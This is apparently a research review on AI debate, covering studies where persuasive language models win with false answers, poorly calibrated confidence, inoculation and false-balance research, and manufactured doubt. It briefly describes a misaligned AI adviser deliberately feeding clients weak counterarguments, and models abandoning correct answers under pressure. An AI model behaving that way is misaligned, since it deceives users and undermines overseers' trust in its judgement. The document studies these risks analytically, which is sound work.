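In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain the correct answer neutrally, a second argue forcefully for a false one, and a third choose between them. Neither side could reply to the other. The five models they tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and often chose the false answer, sometimes with high confidence. This shows that a persuasive style can outweigh correctness. Because no model argued forcefully for the correct answer, the experiment doesn't show whether style helps false answers more than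 true ones.

Other researchers have several models discuss a question and revise their own answers without a separate judge, and usually call this debate too. Models often abandon right answers in these discussions. In *SLMJury*, when small models disagreed at the start, wrong peers persuaded the correct one to abandon its answer in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that telling models they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce such switches, which in many cases became more common.

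Stronger reasoners seem to do better. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two reasoning models debate questions of cause and effect. When they disagreed, the discussion corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong. A model that can work through an argument itself has less need to rely on the other model's apparent confidence.

How sure a model sounds is a nearly useless guide to whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between models' confidence after a discussion and their correctness was only 0.10. Answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for answers given with 60 to 70 per cent confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those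 that ended in a right one. In the most extreme case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a model discussing hard arithmetic problems reported an average confidence of 98 out of 100 and was right 14 per cent of the time. Users have even less reason to trust an advocate's tone in a debate with assigned sides, because the advocate would sound certain whichever side it was assigned.

Jones and colleagues found that people who are unsure of an answer are not much better protected, and note that people probably turn to AI on just such questions. Their fourth experiment compared human and AI persuaders. Humans were significantly more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but AI models were not. Humans who argued for the truth succeeded about as often when they had originally got the question wrong (57 per cent) as when they had got it right (55 per cent). So a true position can help even an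 advocate who didn't believe it beforehand, which is what a debate with assigned sides needs. The lack of a clear advantage for AI persuaders who argued for the truth is less reassuring.

### A small model of truth against style

A simple formula shows how these results fit together. Suppose the chance that the truth wins a debate is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + r)).

Here t is the true side's advantage when both sides argue equally well, and r is the rhetorical gap, which is positive when the true side has the better style and negative when the false side does. Both are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. If t and r cancel out, the true side wins half the time.

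Liu and colleagues' data give one measured value of r, which is 0.366 for the styles they altered. That would take an evenly matched advocate from 50 to 59 per cent. The average shift in their study was 8.6 points rather than 9 because people already leaned towards the first speaker.

The accuracy of human judges after ordinary debates gives a rough value for t, although it also reflects what they knew beforehand. The table uses the plain detective debates, the three groups of readers in Carro and colleagues' technology study, Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, and Khan and colleagues' hidden stories. Its figures rest on the assumption that the same style would have the same effect on the log-odds in each.

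| Subject of the debate | t | Truth wins, equal style | Truth wins, falsehood has the better style | Truth wins, truth has the better style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective stories | 0.06 | 51% | 42% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | 0.35 | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| COVID-19 claims | 0.85 | 70% | 62% | 77% |
| Hidden stories with checked quotations | 1.99 | 88% | 84% | 91% |

For the unfamiliar technologies, one advantage in style for the false side is enough to cancel the true side's advantage from being correct. With hidden stories and checked quotations, the false side would need an advantage in style more than five times as large. Across the 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured value, the 50 per cent in the technologies row could be anywhere from 44 to 55 per cent.

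Random differences in style do little harm on average. If the correct side had the better style in half of the technology debates and the wrong side had it in the other half, the correct side would win 58 per cent of them instead of 59. Accuracy drops substantially only if the wrong side regularly has the better style, for instance because an advocate with little evidence compensates with rhetoric.

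Training can change t as well as r. When both sides of a story debate got better at winning, they found more evidence, and the truth's advantage grew. An increase in accuracy from 75 to 79 per cent, for example, would add 0.23 to t. The critics that won almost every debate had such a large r that t made little difference. Word limits and judging criteria reduce r, but they may fail against a style that nobody anticipated. Sources that users can open and check should raise t, which helps the correct side whatever style its opponent uses.

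## What persuasion research found about hearing the other side

Someone who reads a debate about a medicine may hear a different argument about it a week later, but the experiments with AI advocates end before that happens. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied whether a speaker convinces more people by raising the objections to a claim or by leaving them out, and whether people who have heard the objections keep believing the claim for longer.

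They distinguish three kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided | Have a flu vaccine this winter. It lowers your risk of serious illness. |
| Two-sided, no refutation | The same, plus: some vaccinated people still catch flu. |
| Two-sided and refutational | The same, plus: some vaccinated people still catch flu, but they are less likely to end up in hospital. |

All three come from one speaker who wants the listener to get the vaccine. In a debate, a second speaker who wants the listener to refuse it would raise the objection, and could reply to the first speaker's answer.

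### A radio programme for soldiers

In early 1945 the US Army worried that its troops expected a quick victory over Japan. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints a report by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) on two radio programmes meant to correct that expectation. In both, a commentator said that the war would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. The first programme spent 15 minutes giving only the reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances involved and the size of Japan's army. The second added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories and Japan's shipping losses. The second programme didn't make the best possible case for a short war or give that case equal time.

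Each programme went out to 214 men during their weekly orientation meetings, and another 197 men heard neither. None of them knew they were in an experiment. Hovland and his co-authors took the percentage of men who raised their estimate of the war's length by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who lowered it, and then subtracted the same net figure for the men who heard neither programme.

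| | Effect of one-sided programme | Effect of two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had expected less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Men who had expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Men who had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| High-school graduates | 35% | 49% |

Including objections made the programme more persuasive to men who disagreed at the start and less persuasive to men who already agreed. About three in four had expected a short war, so the two programmes did equally well overall. Among men who already agreed and hadn't finished high school, the two-sided programme had an effect of −3 per cent, against 64 per cent for the one-sided version. That group was very small, but a gap that large was unlikely to be due to chance.

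Both programmes left out the possibility that Russia would join the war against Japan, which had been in the news that week. Among men who heard the two-sided version, 23 per cent wrote that this was missing, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The omission also reduced trust in the two-sided version more. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on Russian help, 37 per cent said the two-sided version did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 per cent for the one-sided version. Hovland and his colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides has to cover everything important that the audience knows about.

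A debate also appears to cover both sides, but most users, unlike the soldiers, won't know enough about the subject to notice a gap.

The forecast was badly wrong, since Japan surrendered little more than three months after Germany. Most military experts had thought the evidence favoured a long war, so the Army wasn't lying. Even so, the two-sided version was better at leading graduates and doubters to a false belief. Like most later studies of this kind, the experiment measured how far people moved towards the speaker's conclusion, and a method that does well on that measure may work just as well for falsehoods.

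### Resistance to the next argument

Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) tested how a later counter-argument affects people who have heard one side of an issue or both. According to Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, people heard a one-sided or a two-sided programme claiming that Russia would not be able to make atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of them heard a counter-argument, which mostly expanded on the objections in the two-sided programme and added some new material. Then everyone gave their opinion again.

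The two programmes worked equally well among people who heard no counter-argument. Among those who did hear it, people who had been through the two-sided programme held on to their new opinion better. Including objections in the programme therefore made a difference only once somebody else raised them, and an experiment that ended on the first day would have missed the benefit. Studies of AI debate could be underestimating the benefit of debate for the same reason.

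There are two reasons for caution. Leon Festinger suggested that the two-sided programme might have set people talking during the week, so conversations with friends may explain part of the result. The claim people held on to was also doubtful again, since the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years before the study appeared.

William McGuire developed the idea into what psychologists call inoculation. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, an inoculating message exposes a person to a weakened objection, along with the answer to it. McGuire worked with beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal, because people have had no practice defending them. McGuire (1961) had people read defences of about 600 words and mark their agreement with a belief on a 15-point scale. Supportive defences gave reasons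 for the belief, while refutational ones raised objections and answered them. In this series of experiments, refutational defences protected beliefs from later attacks much better than supportive ones did, and gave some protection even against objections they hadn't mentioned.

Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, combined the results of several decades of such experiments. People who received an inoculating message resisted a later attack better than people who received none, by 0.43 standard deviations. The average inoculated person was therefore more resistant than about two-thirds of those who received none. The advantage over people who received a supportive message was about half as large, at 0.22 standard deviations.

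Effects outside the laboratory look smaller. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short YouTube adverts that explain common manipulation techniques. On a test question within a day of viewing, viewers were about five percentage points better than other users at recognising a technique. That is a decent effect for a short advert, but recognising a technique in a quiz doesn't show that someone would resist it in an argument. The videos also taught techniques rather than refuting particular claims, so they resemble a debate less than McGuire's messages do.

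Inoculation may work because people learn how to answer an objection by watching someone else do it. If so, practice should work better than watching. *Argument refutation training as explanation for the mechanism of resistance* (2025) compared ordinary inoculation messages with one that trained people to refute arguments. The training produced more resistance and left people more confident that they could refute future attacks. Someone reading a debate only watches. Asking readers to answer one side's best point before they see the other side's reply might make them more resistant, but no study of AI debate has tried this.

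Inoculation can protect a false belief as easily as a true one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a dishonest adviser that gives its client deliberately weak counterarguments, which would in effect inoculate the client against the truth. An advocate in a debate can try the same thing by describing its opponent's case badly before the opponent has spoken, but the opponent then gets to state the case properly.

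### Remembering the claim and forgetting who made it

Readers of a debate with assigned sides may discount an advocate's claims because they know the advocate had to make them. An experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951, also in Schramm) suggests that this protection can wear off. Yale students read articles that the researchers credited to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. For example, they credited the same article on atomic submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

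| Net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article | Trustworthy source | Untrustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

After a month, the source made no clear difference. Hovland and his colleagues called the delayed rise a sleeper effect, and thought people might remember what they had read but not who wrote it. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, so distrust had affected only whether they accepted the article.

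Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and nobody refuted the articles, as an opposing advocate would in a debate. But if the effect carries over to AI debate, the false side could become more believable over the following weeks. A developer could check for this by asking users the same question again a month later.

### How large the differences are

The early experiments used a few topics each, and later researchers pooled the results of many. They also separated refutational messages, which answer objections, from messages that only mention them, a distinction the Army programme had not made clearly. The largest meta-analysis is O'Keefe's, from 1999. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that it found refutational messages slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that only mention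 objections were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.

If half of all listeners end up persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that the refutational message persuades 54 in 100 and the one-sided message 46. A message that raises objections without answering them persuades 47.5 in 100, compared with 52.5 for the one-sided message.

Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same order for the three kinds of message. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment that checked an earlier meta-analysis using 17 different messages, also found this order, and the effects were consistent across the messages.

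That consistency has not held up across the wider literature. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. With both types of two-sided message pooled, the average difference was almost exactly zero. Their prediction interval is more useful than the average because it gives the range in which the next similar study's result will probably fall, from −0.28 to 0.27. A two-sided message could therefore do much better than a one-sided one in some settings and much worse in others, so we can't expect to predict how a particular debate tool will work from a general rule about two-sided messages.

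O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 30 such choices, including humour, stories and fear. The likely range stayed above zero for only two of them. One was the amount of evidence in the message, with an average correlation of 0.23 and a range from 0.04 to 0.40. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' results for chatbots. An advocate can apparently rely on more evidence to help its case, but not on admitting objections.

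The 2002 paper also describes a result more encouraging for debate. Good arguments persuade more than bad ones, and the gap grows when people think harder about what they are reading, for instance because the topic affects them personally, as a question about their own medicine would. Hearing two sides should favour the side with the better arguments if it makes people read more critically, but it may do the opposite if it only gives them more to read.

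### When the two sides come from rivals

In nearly all of this research, one speaker describes both sides and supports one of them. That speaker chooses the objections, usually ones that are easy to answer, and may earn some trust by admitting them. In a debate, a rival chooses the most damaging objection and never concedes that it has been answered. The findings on refutational messages therefore apply best to a single assistant that raises and answers objections to its own advice. They apply only indirectly to a debate, because how well an objection is answered there depends on how well the other advocate argues.

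Political scientists' experiments on framing come closer to the case of two rivals. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. Before 2004, most framing experiments showed each person a single frame, and opinions shifted a lot. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, pointed out that in politics people usually hear opposing frames. In one experiment, they asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Mentioning free speech raised support, and mentioning the risk of violence lowered it. People who heard both frames gave answers in between, and their answers matched their existing political principles more closely than the answers of people who heard only one.

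That is a good outcome on a question like the rally, where people's own values should decide. It is much less reassuring on whether cloth masks work as well as surgical ones, because a person whose answer fits their political outlook more closely may be no nearer the truth. People who start with different outlooks could even end up further apart.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested which frames win when people see competing ones. One issue was a plan to limit a city's growth. They first had people rate how convincing various frames were, then showed different combinations to other people. Two strong opposing frames, one about preserving open space and one about economic costs, largely cancelled each other out. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. Weak frames sometimes pushed people further towards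 the strong frame on the other side.

So repetition alone doesn't make a weak argument win, at least when people also hear a strong one. But Chong and Druckman called a frame strong if people found it convincing, and didn't claim that strong frames were better reasoned or more accurate. Competing frames partly cancelled each other out, as in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, where a rival made both true and false arguments less effective.

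In a 2010 follow-up, Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the earlier one had faded. This favours debate as a format, because a user who consults one chatbot this week and a rival next week may just agree with the second, whereas a debate presents both cases together.

Order can matter within a single session too. Cohen reviews experiments from the 1950s in which different speakers argued each side in turn. In a study by Hovland and Mandell, some groups favoured the first speaker but most favoured the second, contradicting an older claim that the first side has the advantage. Readers of Liu and colleagues' detective debates leaned towards the first speaker, but given the earlier results, that preference may not hold in other debates.

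The second side reliably moved people less if they had already written down their opinion for publication after hearing only the first side. Writing the same opinion anonymously did not have this effect. A debate tool can safely ask for a private first impression, but it shouldn't invite users to post a verdict before both advocates have spoken.

Cohen also mentions research by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky, which found that including facts for the other side weakened a message if listeners hadn't heard them before, and that leaving them out weakened it if listeners already knew them. Almost everything an opposing advocate says about medicine is new to a person with no medical training, so its objections could shake a correct belief more in that person than in a doctor.

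### AI messages that answer objections

Recent experiments with AI mostly test one argument at a time, though in some the AI answers objections or argues against a view the person already holds. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on two experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues with nearly 3,700 Americans. An AI argued against each person's opinion on immigration or schools. Some people read a general paragraph, some read a paragraph tailored to them, and others had a six-turn debate with the AI or an interview in which it asked them to reflect on their views. Opinions moved about 2.5 to 4 points towards the other side, and none of the more elaborate methods moved them more than the general paragraph did.

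Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversations persuaded people considerably more than a written message. Argyle and colleagues checked that their AI made the same core arguments in every format, while Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots could add new facts with each reply. The extra information probably explains more of the difference than the back-and-forth does. If so, that is another reason to show users two written cases side by side, provided the cases contain as much evidence as a conversation would.

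In Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy theories, the model asked people for their reasons and answered them, which is the nearest thing to a refutational message from an AI. In Palod and colleagues' exam study, one AI gave the arguments for and against its own answer, which is the nearest thing to a two-sided message. Both approaches helped people judge the claim in front of them, but neither study tested whether people could judge the next claim on their own.

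In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake over a month. Participants discussed each item with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to talk them out of any wrong answer, and then judged new items without help. They were 21 per cent more accurate while they had the AI. By the fourth week, though, their accuracy without it had fallen 15.3 per cent from its starting level, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

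This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn to refute claims by watching a refutation. Participants probably relied on the AI instead of judging the items themselves. They had good reason to, because Rani and colleagues had removed every item that the AI got wrong. The study was small, and each unaided test had only four new items per person, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

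A debate might avoid this problem because users get no single answer to rely on and have to decide for themselves. The experiment by Rani and colleagues could test this directly if some participants heard two opposed advocates instead of the one assistant, and everyone again judged new items alone at the end of the month.

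## Whether opposing AI arguments create doubt or polarise

Hearing both sides won't necessarily bring a user nearer the truth. Some people may remember only the arguments they already agreed with and become more extreme (polarisation). Others may see two advocates with equal time and assume that experts are equally divided, even when nearly all of them agree (false balance). A company that profits from public indecision could also use such debates to prolong it.

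### Polarisation

Much of the fear of polarisation goes back to *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Students found the study that supported their own view more convincing. Afterwards, both groups said they had moved further towards the side they started on.

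If that were typical, debate would be a poor safeguard. But Lord and his co-authors relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed, which may be inaccurate. All the students also read mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three larger experiments, one on the death penalty, and randomly varied the evidence people read. People on both sides moved slightly towards the evidence, even when it contradicted their views. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested whether correcting a false claim makes people believe it more. They tested more than 10,000 people on 52 issues, choosing divisive topics where this seemed likely, and concluded that it is very rare, if it happens at all.

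Debate could still push users apart without any backfire, because they may give the opposing argument some weight but give more to the argument for their own side. Suppose one user is 80 per cent sure of a claim and another is 20 per cent sure. Each thinks the argument for their own side multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and that the opposing argument halves them. The first user's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89 per cent, while the second user's confidence in the claim falls to 11 per cent.

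Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates are the closest test of whether opposing AI arguments polarise people. Participants with mainstream views and those with sceptical views both became more accurate, so they don't seem to have moved apart on those claims.

Polarisation does sometimes happen. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, showed Americans a text that cast doubt on how far climate scientists agree. Strong supporters of free markets became less likely to accept that humans are warming the planet, while people with little enthusiasm for free markets became more likely to. But nobody answered the text, as an opposing advocate would in a debate. On the whole, polarisation is a fairly weak reason to reject debate.

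### Equal room for unequal evidence

There is better evidence that false balance creates doubt. Dixon, Clarke and their colleagues showed people newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Some articles gave only the dominant expert view, and others also included claims that the link was real. People who read the articles with both views were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and they thought experts disagreed more.

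An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. In one experiment, 393 Americans saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed or disagreed with a statement. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and 2 per cent disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and knew that the comments had been chosen to represent both sides.

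The two comments made people think the economists agreed less, even though the percentages were on the same screen. The effect was large for the two statements that most economists supported and small for two on which they were divided. People were also less likely to say there was enough agreement on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

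The effect can be small when people have precise figures, as in Koehler's film experiments. Participants saw how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews and estimated its overall score out of 100. In the first experiment, those who also read the best and worst reviews gave good films 88 on average instead of 90, and mediocre films 54 instead of 55. The effect was larger in a later version that made people rate each review first. This is a bad sign for debate, where people are meant to pay close attention to both cases. Koehler suggests that a video of two experts debating might also distort perceptions more than two written comments.

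People can come to think that experts disagree without changing their own minds. In another experiment by Cook and colleagues, a news article that put climate scientists alongside contrarians lowered people's estimate of scientific agreement from 69 to 64 per cent (the true figure is about 97). Their own acceptance of climate change also fell a little, but that difference could be due to chance.

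A debate differs from most balanced articles because each side answers the other. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments on how much an answer helps. People followed a discussion in which a science denier argued against something like vaccination. When nobody replied, participants' attitudes to vaccination worsened and their intention to get vaccinated weakened. Giving the facts reduced the damage, and so did exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques. Doing both was no better than doing one. Replying didn't backfire, even among groups that seemed vulnerable, such as American conservatives.

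This is good evidence for answering a denier who already has an audience. But when a user asks about vaccines and a debate tool assigns one advocate to argue against vaccination, the tool introduces the false case. Debate should therefore be compared with an accurate assistant that never makes that case, and it may well do worse.

### How a user who is 95 per cent sure could lose confidence

Suppose a user is 95 per cent sure, correctly, that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. The user then reads a debate between two equally polished advocates and treats their cases as equally strong evidence.

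Equal evidence shouldn't change the user's mind. A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If one case triples the odds and the other divides them by three, the odds are still 19 to 1. The user loses confidence only by drawing a further conclusion from how even the debate was:

| What the user concludes from an even debate | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| The two cases cancel out | 95% |
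| The science is probably less settled than it seemed | 76% |
| The debate shows all the evidence there is | 50% |

The middle row comes from reasoning that sounds sensible. Suppose the user first thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the science was settled in the vaccine's favour and a 10 per cent chance that it was open, in which case the claim was as likely to be false as true. The user's confidence in the claim was then 95 per cent. The user also assumes that one in ten settled questions would produce an even debate, compared with eight in ten open ones. Out of 100 questions like this, the 90 settled ones produce 9 even debates and the 10 open ones produce 8. After an even debate, the chance that the science is settled is therefore 9 in 17, and the user's confidence in the claim falls to 76 per cent.

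The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is out of date. It used to be hard to find a well-informed person who would argue well against a settled fact, so finding one was some evidence that the fact was in doubt. A language model can argue fluently for almost anything. If settled questions also produced even debates eight times in ten, the user should stay at 95 per cent.

A parent who is 76 per cent sure still holds the correct belief, but would now put off vaccinating a child if they wanted to be 90 per cent sure first.

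The same loss of confidence would help someone who was 95 per cent sure of a false claim. Rahman and colleagues' participants were often wrong and overconfident, so some extra doubt was good for them. Extra doubt would do more harm than good on subjects where most users are already right. A study that uses only difficult or misleading claims can make debate look safer than it would be across all the questions people ask.

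### Doubt as a business strategy

In January 1954, American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. The companies promised to pay for research and told readers that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer. A 1969 internal document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product".

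Tobacco companies didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe, because a smoker who thought scientists were still arguing had a reason to wait for the answer and would probably keep smoking in the meantime.

A company that benefits from public doubt gains as much from leaving people unsure as from persuading them. Debates are usually scored only by which side the judge picks, so the scores don't capture this effect. Suppose every user in a debate about smoking correctly decides that it causes cancer, but their average confidence falls from 95 to 76 per cent. The honest advocate has won every debate, even though the tobacco company has created some of the doubt it wanted. To detect this, a developer has to measure users' confidence, and preferably what they do afterwards, on questions with a well-established answer.

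AI advocates would make the strategy cheaper. Tobacco companies had to find scientists who would defend their position, pay for research and build institutions that looked independent. A language model can make a competent case against any finding in seconds, and a company could use one to write thousands of versions for different readers. The company could also publicise real debates from a neutral tool as evidence that the question is still open.

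A debate tool has an advantage over a newspaper advertisement because it shows the user an answer to each false claim. The strategy of creating doubt may also become less effective over time because arguments are so easy to produce, if people learn that a fluent case against something isn't evidence of real disagreement. Nobody knows whether they will learn this, or how long it would take.

Banning debate tools wouldn't stop companies from manufacturing doubt, because a company could also spread it through a single chatbot. Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would work quite well. Debate adds the risk that an honest developer, trying to be fair, could produce the same doubt by accident.

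### How people respond when an AI disagrees

People seem to gain more confidence when an AI agrees with them than they lose when it disagrees. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people using AI to work out a diagnosis, agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points on the study's scale, while disagreement lowered it by 0.09. In a debate between two opposite answers, one advocate agrees with the user and the other disagrees. If the two effects added up, almost everyone would end up more confident in their original answer.

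The average for disagreement doesn't show that some people switched sides, so that reading is too simple. Some participants kept their answer and became moderately less sure of it. Others adopted the AI's answer and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own, so an experiment that measured only confidence would have missed their change of opinion.

Other research suggests that people resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to see an AI's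 position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

This may be a reason to add a second advocate, which would raise objections that the user doesn't bother to make. It also counts against the idea that people will ignore whichever advocate they disagree with.

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked people's eyes while they read AI debates. Forty participants, mostly college students, explored controversial topics such as abortion, animal testing and space colonisation. For half the topics, they used a system in which GPT-4 played several characters with different views, such as a space scientist and an environmentalist. For the other half, they used a search engine that sorted web passages into arguments for and against.

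After adjusting for the amount of text, Shi and colleagues found that people using the debate system looked at arguments against their own view for about 16 per cent longer than at arguments for it. With the search engine, the gap was about 10 per cent and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that debate reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The evidence for that is thin, because people looked longer at opposing arguments in both systems, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference between the two gaps.

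Looking longer didn't clearly change more minds either:

| Opinion of the proposal afterwards | Search engine | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Less supportive | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| More supportive | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Unchanged | 68.2% | 62.5% |

The small difference in how many opinions stayed the same could easily be due to chance. But debate made people less supportive of the proposals, compared with the search engine. This may be partly because people had chosen slightly more characters who opposed the proposals than supported them. Debate may also make any proposal for change look riskier, which would suit someone who wants things to stay as they are.

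These figures can't show whether debate polarises people, because someone who became less supportive might have been a supporter moving towards the middle or an opponent becoming more extreme. Most of the topics also depend on people's values, so the study can't measure whether anyone got closer to the truth. Some participants complained that the debates gave them no clear solution, which is a reasonable complaint if they wanted an answer.

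A disagreement between two AI systems can also make the subject itself seem uncertain. In an experiment described in Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026), 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with a simulated doctor, who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. A second AI then agreed or disagreed. When it disagreed, people saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor seemed lazier. These effects appeared only when the doctor seemed human to them, so they might be weaker with two AIs arguing in plain text. The experiment measured people's impressions and didn't test whether their doubt was justified.

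### Stating the balance of evidence beside the debate

A developer could put a short statement next to the debate saying how much of the evidence, or how many of the experts, support each side. Cook and colleagues tried this with their balanced climate article, and also tried explaining how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public:

| What people read | Their estimate of agreement among climate scientists |
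|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% |
| Explanation of the tobacco strategy, then the article | 70.0% |
| Statement that 97 per cent agree, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% |

The statement worked much better than the explanation, and adding the explanation to it didn't help further. People may have been partly repeating a number they had just read. No group read the statement without the balanced article, so the article could still have lowered the estimates of those who read both. The explanation gave no figures but roughly cancelled out the article's effect. A debate tool could give users a similar explanation: it told each advocate which side to take and would have produced two confident cases whatever the evidence. But Koehler's participants knew how the comments had been chosen and were still affected by them.

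Northwestern University (2022) reported on another study in which false balance led people to doubt the consensus on climate change. In that study too, a statement stressing expert agreement reduced the weight readers gave to climate deniers.

Correcting people's estimates of expert agreement may not change what they believe or support. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critique of one influential study of messages about expert consensus, cites an experiment in which such messages had no effect on support for climate policy, and another in which they didn't change beliefs about climate change. One study also reported that the messages backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. Telling users how expert opinion divides can therefore reduce the false impression that experts are evenly split without persuading the people who most distrust experts.

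Koehler suggests an experiment in which people see comments in proportion to expert opinion, which should help if seeing one comment from each side makes them assume opinion is evenly split. With the carbon tax, that would mean dozens of comments in favour for every one against. The approach would suit debate tools well, since they could show a few dozen one-line expert views before the debate starts, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI advocates.

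Shi and colleagues warn that staging a debate on a settled scientific question, such as whether the Earth is flat, can be harmful because it gives the false side standing it doesn't deserve. They suggest labelling each argument's reliability or leaving out arguments below a minimum standard. If weak arguments are left out, the characters in the debate might all support the same answer for different reasons. Shi and colleagues would make exceptions, such as for a science teacher who wants to understand why people believe the Earth is flat.

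All of these remedies need someone to judge what the evidence supports. For some questions, an outside source already does this, such as the panel of economists that Koehler used or a published review of medical trials. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such source, so a model would have to write the summary of the evidence.

That model would need to keep to its judgement while an advocate argued against it. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, discusses a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London that tested this on climate questions. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 AI models, and all 15 abandoned a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three models gave way. A developer could have the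 model write the statement before the debate begins, so that neither advocate can argue it out of its judgement.

If a model can reliably state the balance of evidence, most users could read that statement and skip the debate. The debate would then mainly be for people who don't trust the statement and want to see it challenged. These people may also be the most likely to take an evenly matched debate as proof that the experts are hiding something. A developer could try to win their trust by having both advocates agree on a few checkable facts before they argue, such as how many large trials found an effect, with links to each trial.

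## Who frames the question, chooses the sides and starts the debate

In most of the experiments, researchers wrote a question and two answers in advance, one of which was true. When someone asks a chatbot what to do about a painful knee, nobody has prepared the answers. Before two advocates can argue, somebody has to decide that a debate is worth having, turn the question into a claim and pick the answers.

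Knowing that one of the two answers must be right helps a judge a lot. Suppose a reader thinks that A and B each have a 40 per cent chance of being right, and that there is a 20 per cent chance both are wrong. If a debate then convinces the reader that A is wrong, their confidence in B should rise to 67 per cent. In an experiment that guarantees one of the two answers is right, it should rise to 100 per cent, even if nobody has given a good reason to believe B.

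### How wording moves the burden of proof

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 300 people took a new painkiller in its only trial, and none had liver damage. This result doesn't prove much, because if the drug harmed 1 person in 100, the trial would still find no cases about 5 per cent of the time. An older painkiller is known to harm 2 people in 100.

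| Question about the liver | Strongest argument | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new drug safe? | The trial was too small to rule out a risk of nearly 1 in 100 | Not shown |
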